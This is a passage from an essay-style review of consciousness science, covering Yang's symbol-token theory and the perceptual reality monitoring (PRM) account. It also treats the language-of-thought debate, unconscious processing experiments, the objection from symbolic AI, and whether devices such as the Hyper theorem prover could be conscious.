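Yang illustrates the difference between the systems with the sum 3.2 + 4.9. System C can estimate the answer from a rough sense of quantity, which people share with many animals. Its answers scatter around the correct value of 8.1, with small errors more common than large ones. System D follows a procedure with digits, so its errors come from faulty steps. Forgetting to carry the one gives 7.1, and dropping the decimal point gives 81.

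A single wrong answer may not reveal which system produced it. If graded estimates have a standard deviation of 15% of the total, or about 1.2 here, an answer of 7.1 is less than one standard deviation from the correct answer and would be ordinary for an estimate. An answer of 81 is 60 standard deviations away, so it almost certainly came from a mistake with symbols. Researchers would need many answers to identify the source of the 7.1. Estimates would include 7.0, 7.2 and 7.3 about as often as 7.1, while forgotten carries would repeatedly produce 7.1.

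Yang also considers 32,000 + 49,000. Graded estimates become less precise in proportion to the total, so their standard deviation grows to about 12,000. But the error from forgetting a carry grows too, giving 71,000. The clustering of the answers still separates the two systems. Much larger numbers make a clearer test, because people can add 3.2 × 10<sup>1000</sup> and 4.9 × 10<sup>1000</sup> by the same procedure even though no one has any sense of such quantities.

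Yang cites no study that counted these errors, and he overstates the contrast when he says that no one would ever answer 5.1. A person who misread the 4 in 4.9 as a 1 would add 3.2 and 1.9 and get 5.1. The example is still good evidence that people can calculate with symbols, but it is weaker evidence about the woman's percept, since she learned arithmetic at school and may see dogs without using anything like it.

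### Yang's five predictions

Yang derives five predictions about patterns of brain activity. "Symbolic regions" are the areas he thinks may hold tokens, including the anterior and medial temporal lobes.

| Prediction | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Change of format | Activity varies along fewer dimensions in symbolic regions than in sensory ones, and the drop is larger for stimuli that people consciously access |
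| Categorical collapse | Two different dogs produce more similar activity in symbolic regions than in sensory ones, while a dog and a bush stay at least as different |
| Link to report | When the same stimulus appears repeatedly, the collapse is strong on trials where the person reports it and weak or absent on the others |
| Order in time | The collapse comes after the sensory activity, and practice shortens the delay but doesn't remove it |
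| Imagery | Imagining or remembering a stimulus partly restores its sensory pattern, with less detail and fewer dimensions but with the categories intact |

Yang reports no test of these predictions. Wadia's recordings of neurons during imagery give the last one some indirect support, but most theories of imagery would also predict the reactivation they show. Reactivation alone does not show that the restored pattern has fewer dimensions and intact categories, which is the distinctive part of the prediction.

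Yang suggests applying his analyses to experiments like the Cogitate Consortium's, where he expects the collapse to appear earlier and more sharply in the temporal lobe than in the front of the brain. Such recordings could test whether and when the collapse occurs, but not its link to report, because the consortium's participants clearly saw all the images. To test that link, he proposes methods such as masking, in which people see a stimulus on some trials and miss an identical one on others.

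The link to report matters most for a theory of access, but it is easy to misread. A question such as "Was it a dog or a bush?" makes the person choose a category, so the collapse may come from preparing the answer. A better experiment would have people turn a dial to match the exact tilt or shade of what they saw. If the collapse still separated seen from unseen stimuli, the need to choose a category could not explain it. Under Yang's theory, people could report such detail because the graded state remains active while the token is present.

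Yang's account and PRM also make different predictions. Yang argues that monitoring one's own states can't be enough for access, because animals decline difficult trials when their evidence is weak and artificial neural networks can estimate their own confidence, both without any change of format. A defender of PRM could reply that the monitor must also send a pointer to a general belief system. But the theories still disagree about a percept that the belief system can reach through a pointer when no category has formed. Under PRM, the percept could be conscious, but on Yang's account the person would not have accessed it.

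### Bengio's consciousness prior

Nine years earlier, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed something similar for machine learning. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, suggested training a neural network on the assumption that a few abstract variables at a time can form a useful statement about the world. The network has a large internal state *h*, which summarises everything it currently represents. An attention mechanism *C* picks a few elements from it to form a much smaller "conscious state" *c*:

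$$c_t = C(h_t, c_{t-1}, z_t).$$

The choice at time *t* also depends on the previous conscious state and on random noise *z*, which helps the system explore different interpretations and plans. If the system sees a pile of blocks near the edge of a table, it might predict whether the pile will fall, even though no one could predict where every block will land. A second network then compares that prediction with what happens. Bengio also wanted the conscious state to refer to variables by name, much as Michel's pointers refer to representations by address.

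Bengio used "consciousness" to mean roughly access to whatever a person is attending to, and he set aside subjective experience. He noted that a conscious state would be easy to turn into a sentence or into the facts and rules of older AI systems, but he did not want to return to those systems. In his proposal, the conscious state remains a list of numbers, which can represent uncertainty and more detail than a sentence.

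A test of Yang's theory can't rely only on a drop in the number of dimensions, because Bengio's proposal also predicts a large drop. In Bengio's account, attention selects a few variables out of many. Those variables could still be graded, so categorical collapse need not occur.

### Evidence for a language of thought

All of this assumes that human thought has a symbolic stage. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the language-of-thought hypothesis, which holds that much of the mind uses sentence-like representations, even without words. They look for six features: separable parts, roles that stay the same whatever fills them, a structure like subject and predicate, logical operators such as "not" and "or", availability for many kinds of inference, and abstract content. A format could have one of these features without the others, so if they regularly occur together in unrelated areas of psychology,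 a common sentence-like format would explain why.

One example from vision is object files, the representations people use to keep track of objects as they move. A person can keep tracking an object after forgetting its colour, and can remember its colour but forget its orientation. People also sometimes swap features between objects, remembering the red of one as belonging to the other. This would not happen if object files were pictures in which colour and shape were inseparable. Object files can also hold abstract content. After a picture of an apple appears on a moving object, people respond faster to the word "apple" on the same object, but a merely associated pair such as bread and butter does not produce this benefit.

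Researchers have tested animals and children on the inference the woman makes about the bush. An experimenter hides one reward in cup A or cup B, hides another in cup C or cup D, and then shows that A is empty. A child who merely avoids the empty cup will pick B, one of the three left, a third of the time, while a child who reasons "A or B, not A, so B" will always pick B. According to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, three- and five-year-olds succeed but children of two and a half do not, and a grey parrot called Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial.

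This result is less decisive than it looks, because an animal could choose B by tracking probabilities, without having any symbol for "or" or "not". At first, each cup has a 50% chance of holding a reward. Once A turns out to be empty, B has a 100% chance, while C and D stay at 50%. The result shows that Griffin updates his expectations correctly, which he could do with graded quantities.

Evidence from adults fits symbols better. Consider the argument "All birds fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins fly." When people are asked only whether they believe the conclusion, they are slower to say it is false if it follows from the premises than if it doesn't, even though the form of the argument is irrelevant to their task. The effect persists when they have to hold other things in memory. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that some logical processing is automatic.

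Kurdi and Dunham make a similar point about attitudes with an experiment. Participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. Their automatic attitudes toward him depended on which shape then appeared. Simple association would have left them neutral, because it would have linked Ibbonif to both "trustworthy" and "malicious".

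### Concept cells and recombination

Yang looks for tokens in the brain, and his best-known example is concept cells, which Quiroga and colleagues discovered in the human medial temporal lobe. He writes that one neuron responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, to her written name and to her spoken name, but not to other faces, names or voices. A photograph and a spoken name have almost nothing in common as signals, so the response doesn't depend on the form of the signal.

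Concept cells don't yet show that the brain combines these representations by rules. Showing this would require evidence that the same activity plays one role in "Aniston saw the dog" and another in "the dog saw Aniston". Researchers can also show a patient only a limited number of pictures, so they can't rule out that a cell responds to things they didn't test.

Other work comes closer to showing combination. Yang cites Tian and colleagues (2026), who recorded from the premotor cortex of macaques during a task that resembled drawing. They found activity that fell into categories, stayed the same across visual contexts, and recurred at different positions in a sequence. Yang's own group analysed how humans and macaques play a version of Pac-Man, and described both as combining a small set of strategies according to a grammar, which was simpler in macaques. The Pac-Man analysis is weaker evidence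 for discrete units because its model was built from discrete strategies, so it would yield discrete strategies even if the player moved between them gradually.

Yang also cites semantic dementia, in which patients with damage to the anterior temporal lobe lose their knowledge of what things are but keep much of their perception. This fits a separation between graded percepts and tokens. It also creates a difficulty, because a patient who no longer knows what a dog is may still see the animal, point to it and walk around it. Yang could say the patient uses a coarser token, such as ANIMAL or THING. But if any token counts, it becomes hard to find a case of access without one.

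### The case for graded processing

The psychologist Gary Lupyan thinks that this evidence describes how educated people can learn to think rather than how thought usually works. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), he points out that even concepts with exact definitions, such as ODD, EVEN and TRIANGLE, are fuzzy and depend on context when people use them. Roles may also be graded. When he and Rissman asked people to sort scenes by who was acting and who was acted upon, about 40% failed to discover the rule in the time allowed. Those who did applied it more readily to scenes that resembled their training scenes and to typical examples of an actor. Resemblance should not have mattered if anything could fill the role of "actor" equally well.

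Lupyan also argues that if thought depended on logical rules, people would find them easier than they do. Children under about five struggle to learn categories defined by very simple rules. Adults have trouble with rules like "one or the other but not both", and their success with even simple rules depends on how easily they can name the features involved. Lupyan suggests that people may learn logical operators, partly through language.

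Defenders of symbols can answer some of this. Limited memory can make a rule hard to apply even if the mind represents it symbolically, and people who hesitate over whether a number is even can usually tell by checking its last digit. Yang needs adults to have symbols, but the symbols don't have to be innate. If tokens came only with words, however, his account would imply that infants and animals have no conscious access, unless they have simpler tokens like those the macaque recordings suggest.

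There is also a middle position, on which thought is graded throughout but behaves enough like symbols for symbolic models to be useful. The settling equation above suggests how this could work. Its variable is always continuous, but after enough time it is almost always close to 1 or −1. Whether one calls the result a symbol depends on whether later processes ignore the small remaining differences. In another commentary, Hartshorne and his co-authors accept that the mind uses language-like representations but argue that they can't be understood apart from its other formats. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues themselves allow for images, maps and graded magnitudes alongside sentences.

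### Block's border between seeing and thinking

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block draws a clearer line between perception and thought. He argues that they differ in format, because perception is picture-like and does not involve concepts. He accepts that perception has categories. Young infants see colours in categories, so two greens look more alike to them than a green and a blue. But he argues that they don't yet have colour concepts, because they fail to use colour in their reasoning about objects. If so, their colour categories belong to perception alone.

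Infants who fail to use colour may still be able to reason about it but not notice that it matters. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants first saw a group of objects that differed in a feature such as colour. The infants could then use that feature to work out how many objects were hidden, and they did so six months earlier than other methods had detected this ability.

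Object files pose a second challenge to the border between perception and thought, since they appear to give perception a sentence-like structure. Lupyan, citing Block, objects that researchers have good reason to treat visual representations as picture-like. A defender of the border could also point out that many of these experiments ask people to remember what they saw. If the sentence-like structure arises in working memory, it is part of thought, not perception. This reply is weaker for tracking, where the objects remain in view, although tracking alone doesn't require abstract content.

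Block's view matters for Yang's predictions because a brain scan that showed similar activity in response to two different dogs might have detected only a perceptual category. Yang agrees that categories in sensory areas are not symbols, since they remain tied to one sense. To find a token, researchers would also need to show that a bark and the word "dog" produce the same pattern, and that the brain uses this pattern in different combinations. If Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are right that perception already contains such tokens, the recoding may happen too early to explain access.

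### Extracting meaning without awareness

Experiments on unseen stimuli can test whether the recoding requires awareness. In masked-word priming, an experimenter flashes a word such as "doctor", hides it with a mask, and then shows a second word, "nurse". If people respond faster to "nurse" after "doctor" than after an unrelated word, their brains have probably extracted some of the meaning of a word they did not see.

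Dubois and Faivre (2014), in *Invisible, but how?*, found that researchers broadly agreed that the brain processes simple visual properties of invisible stimuli, but still disagreed about whether it processes their meaning or other complex properties. They warned that results can depend on how and when researchers measure visibility, where people direct their attention, and whether a study has enough participants.

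Some experiments have found that people process numbers unconsciously. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) had people compare visible numbers after masked ones. How quickly people responded depended on whether the masked number called for the same answer as the visible one. This effect disappeared when people were not attending to the moment when the numbers appeared, so unconscious processing of numbers is not fully automatic. The results also suggest that attention and awareness are different, since people attended to the right moment and still did not see the masked number.

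It is less clear that these people extracted a symbol. A masked 4 could influence a comparison just by activating a rough sense of a small quantity, which Yang would assign to System C. If the same digits also appear as visible targets, people might learn to link each digit's shape with a response without processing its meaning. And "doctor" could speed up responses to "nurse" because their graded representations overlap. Better evidence would come from primes that people had never responded to and that worked across formats, such as an unseen picture of an apple that speeds up responses to the word "apple" but not "pear".

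### Chaining two operations

Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, studied how people use the result of one mental operation in another. The task was something like adding 2 to a digit and then deciding whether the sum is greater than 5. People could carry out each operation alone on a digit they did not consciously see, but they could not chain the two without consciously perceiving the digit.

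Even with visible digits, the chaining was imperfect. The second operation began before the first had finished, and initially it worked on the digit itself. If the digit is 4, the correct answer is "greater", because 4 + 2 is 6, but the comparison starts with the 4 and favors "smaller" until the sum is available. Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, found that people were slower and more variable when one task depended on the result of another than when they did two independent tasks in a row.

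The simplest reading is that the brain can extract a single token unconsciously but needs consciousness to pass it from one step to the next. Multiplicative error offers a different explanation. Suppose each operation has two possible outcomes, and people get each one right 55% of the time with an unseen digit. The final answer is right if both steps are right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel:

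$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505.$$

If people got each operation right 55% of the time, they would get the chain right only 50.5% of the time, half a percentage point better than chance. An experiment would need about 800 trials to have a good chance of detecting the effect in a single operation, and about 80,000 to detect it in the chain. People could therefore chain operations unconsciously without experimenters detecting it. This explanation weakens as performance on the single operations improves. If people got each one right 70% of the time, they should get the chain right 58% of the time.

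Unseen signals may also fade too soon. *The Brain's Router*, which simulates how a brain could link its specialised processors in new sequences, puts each step at 100 to 500 milliseconds. In the macaque recordings that Rolls cites, a masked face made neurons fire for only about 30 milliseconds. A signal this brief could start one operation but might be gone before the next one could use it. The problem would then be how long the signal lasts, and consciousness would matter only if it makes signals last.

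### Claims of unconscious arithmetic

Continuous flash suppression can avoid the problem of fading by keeping a stimulus on the screen but out of awareness for much longer than a mask can. Researchers show the stimulus to one eye and a rapid series of patterns to the other. Sklar and colleagues used this technique in nine experiments with phrases and equations, and concluded that people can read and do arithmetic unconsciously. Solving 9 − 3 − 4 without consciously seeing it would require subtracting 4 from the result of an earlier subtraction, which is the kind of chain that Sackur and Dehaene's participants could not manage.

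*Regressive research* gives reasons to doubt this conclusion. Only three of the nine experiments included an objective test of whether people could see the stimuli. Researchers who use such a test often keep only the participants who score no better than chance. But scores depend partly on luck, so some of those participants will have seen something.

Suppose half the participants see nothing and guess correctly 50% of the time, while the other half see a little and are right 60% of the time. Everyone takes a 20-trial test, and the researchers keep those who get 10 or fewer right. They keep 59% of the people who saw nothing, but also 24% of those who saw a little. About 29% of the supposedly unaware group would then have some awareness, and these people could produce the whole effect. It would help to use a longer test, or to include everyone in the analysis and estimate how the effect depends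 on awareness.

*Definitely maybe* also questions whether flash suppression can settle claims about unconscious reading and arithmetic. In *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023) describe findings with the technique as strikingly mixed. They tested whether drawing attention away from a suppressed number would let the brain process it more deeply, as some researchers had suggested, and found that it made no difference. Evidence for unconscious arithmetic is therefore a poor basis for rejecting the idea that chaining needs consciousness.

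Logical inference may be another exception. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Reverberi and others in which people made an inference of the form "if A then B; A; so B" from premises they did not consciously see. This inference combines two premises, so it involves more than recognizing a single symbol. But it is only one step, and no later step has to use its conclusion.

Suppose that single tokens form unconsciously and that only chaining them needs consciousness. The woman's brain might then classify the shape as a dog before she is aware of it, so she might recognise a bark a little faster. But she could not yet reason that it is the neighbour's dog, that this dog bites, and that she should cross. Yang's map from graded states to tokens would come before conscious access, and access would mean keeping a token available for the next step. This would bring his theory closer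 to global workspace theories.

Yang could reply that access requires the token and the graded state to be active together and in correspondence. An unseen word might produce a token that never sends activity back to the sensory areas, and so not reach access. But this defence does less to protect his prediction that the collapse into categories should be weak or absent when people fail to report a stimulus. That prediction would be wrong if researchers found a strong collapse for words that people could not report, and the same pattern for pictures of the same things.

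## The objection from good old-fashioned AI

Yang's tokens, Michel's pointers and Rolls's plans all give symbols some role in consciousness. GOFAI used symbols to explain nearly all of the mind, and most AI researchers have since turned to other methods. Whether interface views share its faults depends on whether they need the parts of GOFAI that failed.

### What GOFAI claimed

The philosopher John Haugeland coined the name "good old-fashioned AI" in 1985, when the approach was about thirty years old. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, proposed in 1976 that a physical system that manipulates symbols has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be such a system.

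*Introductory Note*, which opens a volume on the philosophy and theory of AI, describes the classical view as the claim that cognition is computation over representations. If that is right, any machine that can run the computation can think. A program that reasoned as people do would also help explain how people reason, so AI and cognitive science would share a subject.

A GOFAI program that had to get the woman home would start with facts about where she is, a goal, and a list of actions with their conditions and effects. It would work out what each action led to, then what each further action led to, until it found a sequence that reached the goal. Programmers would supply the facts and rules. *Fast and slow intelligence and their problems*, a chapter that compares GOFAI with neural networks, notes that the original approach was meant to produce intelligence without any learning, but required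 more computation and programming.

### Why GOFAI lost ground

Both costs were high. If a planner can choose among *b* actions at each of *d* steps, it faces

$$b^d$$

possible sequences. Ten actions and twelve steps already give a trillion. The board game Go has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, so no program can examine them all.

The rules were also brittle, because everyday generalisations have exceptions. ConceptNet, a large database of common knowledge, records that dogs have fur. Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon (2020), in *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning*, translated this into a logical rule about every dog. Suppose a program has this rule and is then told that the neighbour's dog is hairless. Its facts now contradict each other, and in classical logic the program could use that contradiction to prove any statement, true or false. Programmers can add exceptions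 for hairless breeds, shaved dogs and sick dogs, but they have to think of each one in advance. Researchers developed logics that tolerate exceptions, but a program using one still needs to know which exceptions matter in a given case.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this difficulty was fundamental. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that people act intelligently by applying rules to facts. A rule applies only in some situations, and if recognising those situations took another rule, that rule would need a further one, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, skills and concerns already make some things stand out as relevant. He drew on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Barthelmeß and colleagues retell Merleau-Ponty's example of a footballer, who experiences the pitch directly in terms of what he is trying to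 do, rather than analysing the ball, the lines and the goal as separate objects.

A separate problem was how symbols get their meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition would lead only to more Chinese words and never to the things they describe. He called this the symbol grounding problem. ConceptNet has the same limitation. Its 1.6 million links between more than 300,000 nodes connect "dog" with "fur" and other words, but not with actual dogs. Harnad suggested grounding a basic set of symbols in categories that a system learns from its senses, and building the other symbols from these.

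Meanwhile, neural networks that learned from examples became much more successful. In 2012 one of them won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and others soon overtook older methods in speech recognition and translation. *Fast and slow intelligence and their problems* observes that networks even did better on tasks that had seemed especially suited to symbols. *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a book on machine cognition, concludes that symbolic processing "has so remarkably goofed" and recommends looking to the brain, the one working example of a cognitive machine.

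Learned networks often need large amounts of data, and they can rely on the wrong cues. A network trained on pictures of indoor cats and outdoor dogs may classify any indoor animal as a cat. Symbolic programs remain useful where the facts and rules are exact, as in checking mathematical proofs. So although the history of AI is strong evidence against hand-written rules as an account of the whole mind, it is weaker evidence on whether one stage of the mind uses discrete representations.

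### Three complaints

The objection from GOFAI seems to have no standard statement. Lau did not raise it under that name when he discussed his book on Brain Inspired. It can be reconstructed as three complaints, each with its own source:

- Interface views assume a rule-following reasoner that people do not have. This extends Dreyfus's critique.
- Symbol systems have run for decades without feeling anything, so it cannot matter to consciousness whether a signal reaches one. This draws on the philosopher John Searle's attack on the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for a mind.
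- A camera, a threshold and a theorem prover would satisfy an interface view, and such a device is obviously not conscious. This resembles an argument that Doerig and colleagues made against several theories of consciousness.

### Whether an interface needs a rule-following reasoner

Lau has faced an objection related to the complaint about rules. He said on the Brain Inspired podcast that first-order theorists sometimes accuse higher-order theorists of over-intellectualising consciousness, as though seeing red were a kind of thought. This charge doesn't apply to the discriminator, because it works automatically. But its output still has to go to something that forms beliefs, and the critic can ask what kind of thing that is.

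*Fast and slow intelligence and their problems* calls the brain's conscious system "GOFAI-like" (like good old-fashioned AI) because it is slow and serial, takes effort, and lets a person explain how they reached a conclusion. In its example, a person glimpses an animal running behind some bushes in the dark and cannot tell by sight whether it is a cat or a dog. The person then remembers that the neighbour has a cat, that no one nearby seems to own a dog, and that cats hunt mice at this hour, and concludes that it was a cat.

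Even this account gives the reasoner only a small part of the work, so its claim is much weaker than Newell and Simon's. The chapter suggests that people overestimate how much of their thinking is conceptual because that part takes effort and is accessible to awareness, while vision uses far more of the brain's resources. It also notes that the brain can perform logical operations only by converting them into neural computations, which is cumbersome.

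GOFAI combined several ideas that one can accept or reject separately. It represented things with discrete symbols, relied on rules that programmers wrote, and applied the same method to everything from vision to planning. Its brittleness is evidence mainly against hand-written rules, and the success of learned networks is evidence against using symbolic methods for every task. An interface view requires neither hand-written rules nor symbolic methods for every task. It treats perception as graded and uses symbols, if at all, only at a later stage, where they could be learned.

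Interface views also give the reasoner a link to perception, which Harnad thought GOFAI lacked. Yang's map connects the symbol DOG with the activity that dogs cause, much as Harnad's proposal connects basic symbols with learned sensory categories. A pointer does less, since it gives only the location of some activity, and the belief system must still recognise that activity as a response to a dog. But both the map and the pointer link the reasoner's contents to perception, while ConceptNet's contents have no such link.

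These replies do not refute Dreyfus's point about skill. A learner driver thinks about each action, while an experienced driver mostly does not, and the footballer may see the goal vividly without drawing any conclusion from it. If conscious perception always had to feed a chain of reasoning, skilled action would be a counterexample. PRM avoids this counterexample because it requires only a disposition to form beliefs, and the footballer could say where the goal was if someone stopped him and asked. Rolls's theory is more vulnerable to it wherever he requires the planning system to be engaged.

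The different views also need different things from the reasoner:

| View | What the later stage must do | How far Dreyfus's critique applies |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | Follow pointers and form beliefs about many subjects | Slightly, since the beliefs could be graded |
| Yang's account | Hold tokens that keep their identity across contexts | Somewhat, since people's concepts may shift with context |
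| Rolls's theory | Combine symbols by syntax and correct the resulting plans | Strongly, if people rarely plan in this way |

### Discrete contents in learned networks

A defender of Yang can point to learned systems in which graded processing feeds a discrete stage, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Its designers first trained a neural network on many expert games to predict an expert's next move. The program then searched possible continuations, as a GOFAI planner would, but concentrated on the moves the network rated highly. *Fast and slow intelligence and their problems* compares the network's predictions to habits that guide deliberate planning.

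AlphaGo shows that a learned network and a symbolic search can work well together, with the network making the search manageable. It does not show that networks develop symbols by themselves, because the rules of Go already divide play into separate moves. The network also gave the search graded preferences among the moves, which makes it closer to a filter that grades signals than to one that only blocks them.

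When a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer, each word is a discrete choice, and the model reads the words back as it continues. No programmer wrote rules for what it should conclude. But its designers required it to produce words, so its discrete output does not show that the network uses discrete symbols internally.

A system may sometimes give exact answers without manipulating symbols. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a scale that returns to zero after 112, much as a clock starts again after twelve hours. They found that the network represented the numbers as positions around circles and added them by a kind of rotation. Its answers were as exact as those of a program with rules for digits, although it computed them with continuous quantities.

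The result weakens the inference from rule-like behaviour to symbols inside the head, on which Yang's account partly depends, though it doesn't show how people add. A belief system could likewise act on contents such as "a dog is there" while representing them continuously. That is compatible with PRM. If human brains turned out to work this way throughout, Yang would have to say that a continuous state counts as a token whenever later processes treat it as one.

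### Symbol systems that no one thinks can feel

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known attack on the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for a mind. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book for answering written questions in Chinese. By matching the shapes of the characters, he could produce answers that satisfied Chinese readers, even though he understood no Chinese. He argued that a computer does the same kind of thing, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

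Searle's example concerns understanding, but a critic can make a parallel point about experience. Theorem provers have manipulated symbols since the 1950s, and hardly anyone thinks they feel anything. If symbolic reasoning involves no feeling by itself, it seems strange that sending it a signal from the eye should make that signal conscious.

The argument needs more than the theorem provers, which show at most that symbolic reasoning is not sufficient for experience. Interface theorists can agree, because a bare theorem prover has no perceptual states to pass to its reasoner. Barthelmeß and colleagues retell an example from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, in which a photodiode beeps when a screen lights up and a digital camera records the screen in far more detail, but neither sees anything. If neither sensors alone nor a reasoner alone is conscious, we still don't know whether a system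 that connected the two would be.

The critic can still ask why connecting perception to symbolic reasoning would help produce consciousness. Adding a printer to a theorem prover also makes a new combination, and no one thinks the printer matters. To argue that this particular connection makes a difference, interface theorists have to rely on evidence from people, such as the experiments on imagery and the vanishing yellow disc. That evidence supports a link between awareness and how the brain treats a signal. It does not show that the symbolic reasoner contributes to the experience, so the objection still has some force against that part of the view.

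### Hyper, a theorem prover read as conscious

Barthelmeß and colleagues accept the idea of a conscious theorem prover, which the complaint assumes everyone will reject. They argue that one can understand Hyper, a theorem prover for first-order logic, as a conscious system under both integrated information theory and global workspace theory, and that it is capable of conscious mind wandering.

Hyper tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by adding the denial of the conclusion to the premises and looking for a contradiction. It builds a tree in which each branch partly describes one way things could be, and it closes any branch that contradicts itself. If every branch closes, the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, so Hyper has proved that the conclusion follows.

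In one example, a separate program translates the sentence "The dog chewed on a bone" into logic: there is a dog, a bone, and an act of chewing that the dog performs on the bone. Hyper then applies background knowledge. One branch implies that the bone is a plant, which contradicts another premise, so Hyper closes that branch. The branch that stays open describes the dog as a carnivore and the bone as dog food. In most applications, Hyper ran out of time before it found a proof, and its output was an open branch like this one.

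Global workspace theory is meant partly to explain how a mind with a very small working memory can use a huge store of knowledge. Hyper's designers faced a similar problem when they connected it to ConceptNet. They wanted to build a system that answers questions, not model consciousness, and Barthelmeß and colleagues take the resemblance as some support for the theory.

The resemblance supports global workspace theory mainly as an account of how to use a lot of knowledge, since two systems can do this in similar ways even if only one of them is conscious. The argument also starts from gradual panpsychism, the view that mind in its simplest form is the ability to process information and that even electrons have rudimentary mental properties. Readers who accept this view will find it easy to attribute some mentality to Hyper, but others may conclude from the resemblance that the theory's conditions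 for consciousness are too weak.

The appeal to integrated information theory has another problem, because the theory measures how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. When a program runs on a computer, those parts are the circuits, and the links among words in ConceptNet are only data the circuits store. Tononi and Christof Koch had already argued in 2015 that an ordinary digital computer would experience next to nothing, even if it perfectly simulated a human brain.

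PRM gives a clearer answer about Hyper. The sentence about the dog reaches Hyper as text, so a discriminator would have no sensory activity to check for noise or imagination. PRM therefore implies that Hyper is not conscious, however well it reasons. Supporters of PRM can reject Barthelmeß and colleagues' conclusion without denying that symbols play a part in human consciousness.

### A camera, a threshold and a theorem prover

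An engineer could supply what Hyper lacks by connecting a camera to it and pointing the camera at the path. Whenever part of the image was dark enough, the system would add the premise "something dark is beside the path", and Hyper would reason from it.

The threshold would have to be strict. In a camera with a million pixels, each with independent random noise, a threshold of three standard deviations from the average in the relevant direction would let through about 1,350 false readings per image. At five standard deviations, only about one image in four would contain any. The engineer could reduce the errors further by combining neighbouring pixels. The system would then have a reliable filter between a graded signal and a symbolic reasoner, but few people would think that it saw the path.

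If PRM implied that this device was conscious, most people would count that against the theory. But the device differs from what PRM describes in at least two ways. It cannot imagine anything, so its filter only separates signal from noise and does not need to distinguish images from the camera from images the system itself produced. It also cannot remain inclined to believe something while rejecting it, as the audience does at the magic show and as PRM requires of a belief system. If the camera's input implies that the performer has vanished and Hyper's stored facts imply that he has not, Hyper can prove anything from the contradiction.

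The engineer could fix both. She could add a network that generates images in the same memory the camera uses, and a discriminator that separates generated images from recorded ones. She could also have the system store "the camera indicates that he has vanished" as a separate kind of premise that counts in favour of a belief without forcing it. None of this would require a large machine. The critic can then ask whether PRM still gives any grounds for denying that the device is conscious.

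Lau has endorsed something close to this possibility. *AI and Consciousness* recounts that he co-authored a 2017 article, led by the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene, which argued that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward changes. Lau later told Brain Inspired that he considered the article unsuccessful. He and Dehaene had not agreed on whether broadcasting information or monitoring it was more basic, and he had come to think that the article left out the nature of the first-order signals. But he still accepted that if the right algorithm is what matters, some robot that ran it would be conscious, a consequence he called strange and unsettling.

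### The small network argument

Doerig and colleagues turned the worry about simple devices into a general test, which a theory fails if it implies that a network with a handful of units is conscious. They argued that higher-order theories have trouble passing this test. Michel and Lau explain the argument in their reply, *Higher-order theories do just fine*.

According to this argument, the theory faces a dilemma about what counts as a higher-order thought. If the term means a thought in the everyday sense, it is unclear how to apply the theory to systems very different from people. Doerig and colleagues call this the "other systems argument". If it means any two-stage computation in which the second stage responds to the first, then tiny networks have higher-order thoughts. For example, one unit could respond to light, and a second could switch on when the first was active enough. The theory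 would then imply that this pair of units is conscious.

Michel and Lau reply that neither of the main higher-order theories implies that every two-stage computation is enough for consciousness. The version that requires a higher-order thought also requires that thought to use concepts, and they doubt that a small network can have any. PRM requires a discriminator that sorts signals by their source and sends its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They regard sending the output to this system as the most important condition.

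Lau gave another reason on Brain Inspired for not counting every later stage as a monitor. Many visual areas receive signals from the primary visual cortex, but they represent features of the world, such as shapes, rather than whether the activity in the primary visual cortex is reliable. When the host asked whether a brain that ended at the second visual area would be conscious, Lau said it probably would not.

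This excludes most simple hierarchies but not all of them. The second unit in the example could be part of a circuit that estimates noise and signals when the first unit's activity is above it. The discriminator in a GAN goes further, because it classifies images by their source. Applying Michel and Lau's conditions to the systems discussed so far gives roughly the following:

| System | Separates signal from noise | Separates its own images from the world's | Has general beliefs and reasoning |
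|---|---|---|---|
| Two units with a threshold | Crudely | No | No |
| Discriminator in a GAN | Not its task | Yes | No |
| Hyper | No sensory signals | No sensory signals | In part |
| Hyper with a camera and a threshold | Yes | It generates none | In part |
| Hyper with a camera, an image generator and a discriminator | Yes | Yes | In part |

The final device fails only the condition in the last column, and only if meeting it "in part" is not enough. Hyper is general in one sense, because it can reason about anything that its premises describe. But it has no goals, makes no decisions, and seldom finished its proofs when it had to use a large store of knowledge. A critic could reasonably ask how much better it would have to become to meet the condition.

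Michel and Lau give no minimum. They wrote that no AI system of the time, large or small, had met their conditions. Language models can now discuss almost any subject and plan long tasks, so it has become harder to exclude machines for lack of general reasoning. Excluding them would have to depend more on the other conditions, which are the ones small networks come closest to meeting.

Fleming gave a different response when the host of Brain Inspired asked what the simplest possible higher-order mechanism would be. He expected no sharp line, only more and less elaborate monitoring. Lau largely agreed, and said that he avoids strict talk of necessary and sufficient conditions. A gradual view makes it less arbitrary to place people far above the simple devices. But it also suggests that Hyper with a camera and a discriminator might be slightly conscious, which is the sort of result that counts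 as a failure in the small network argument.

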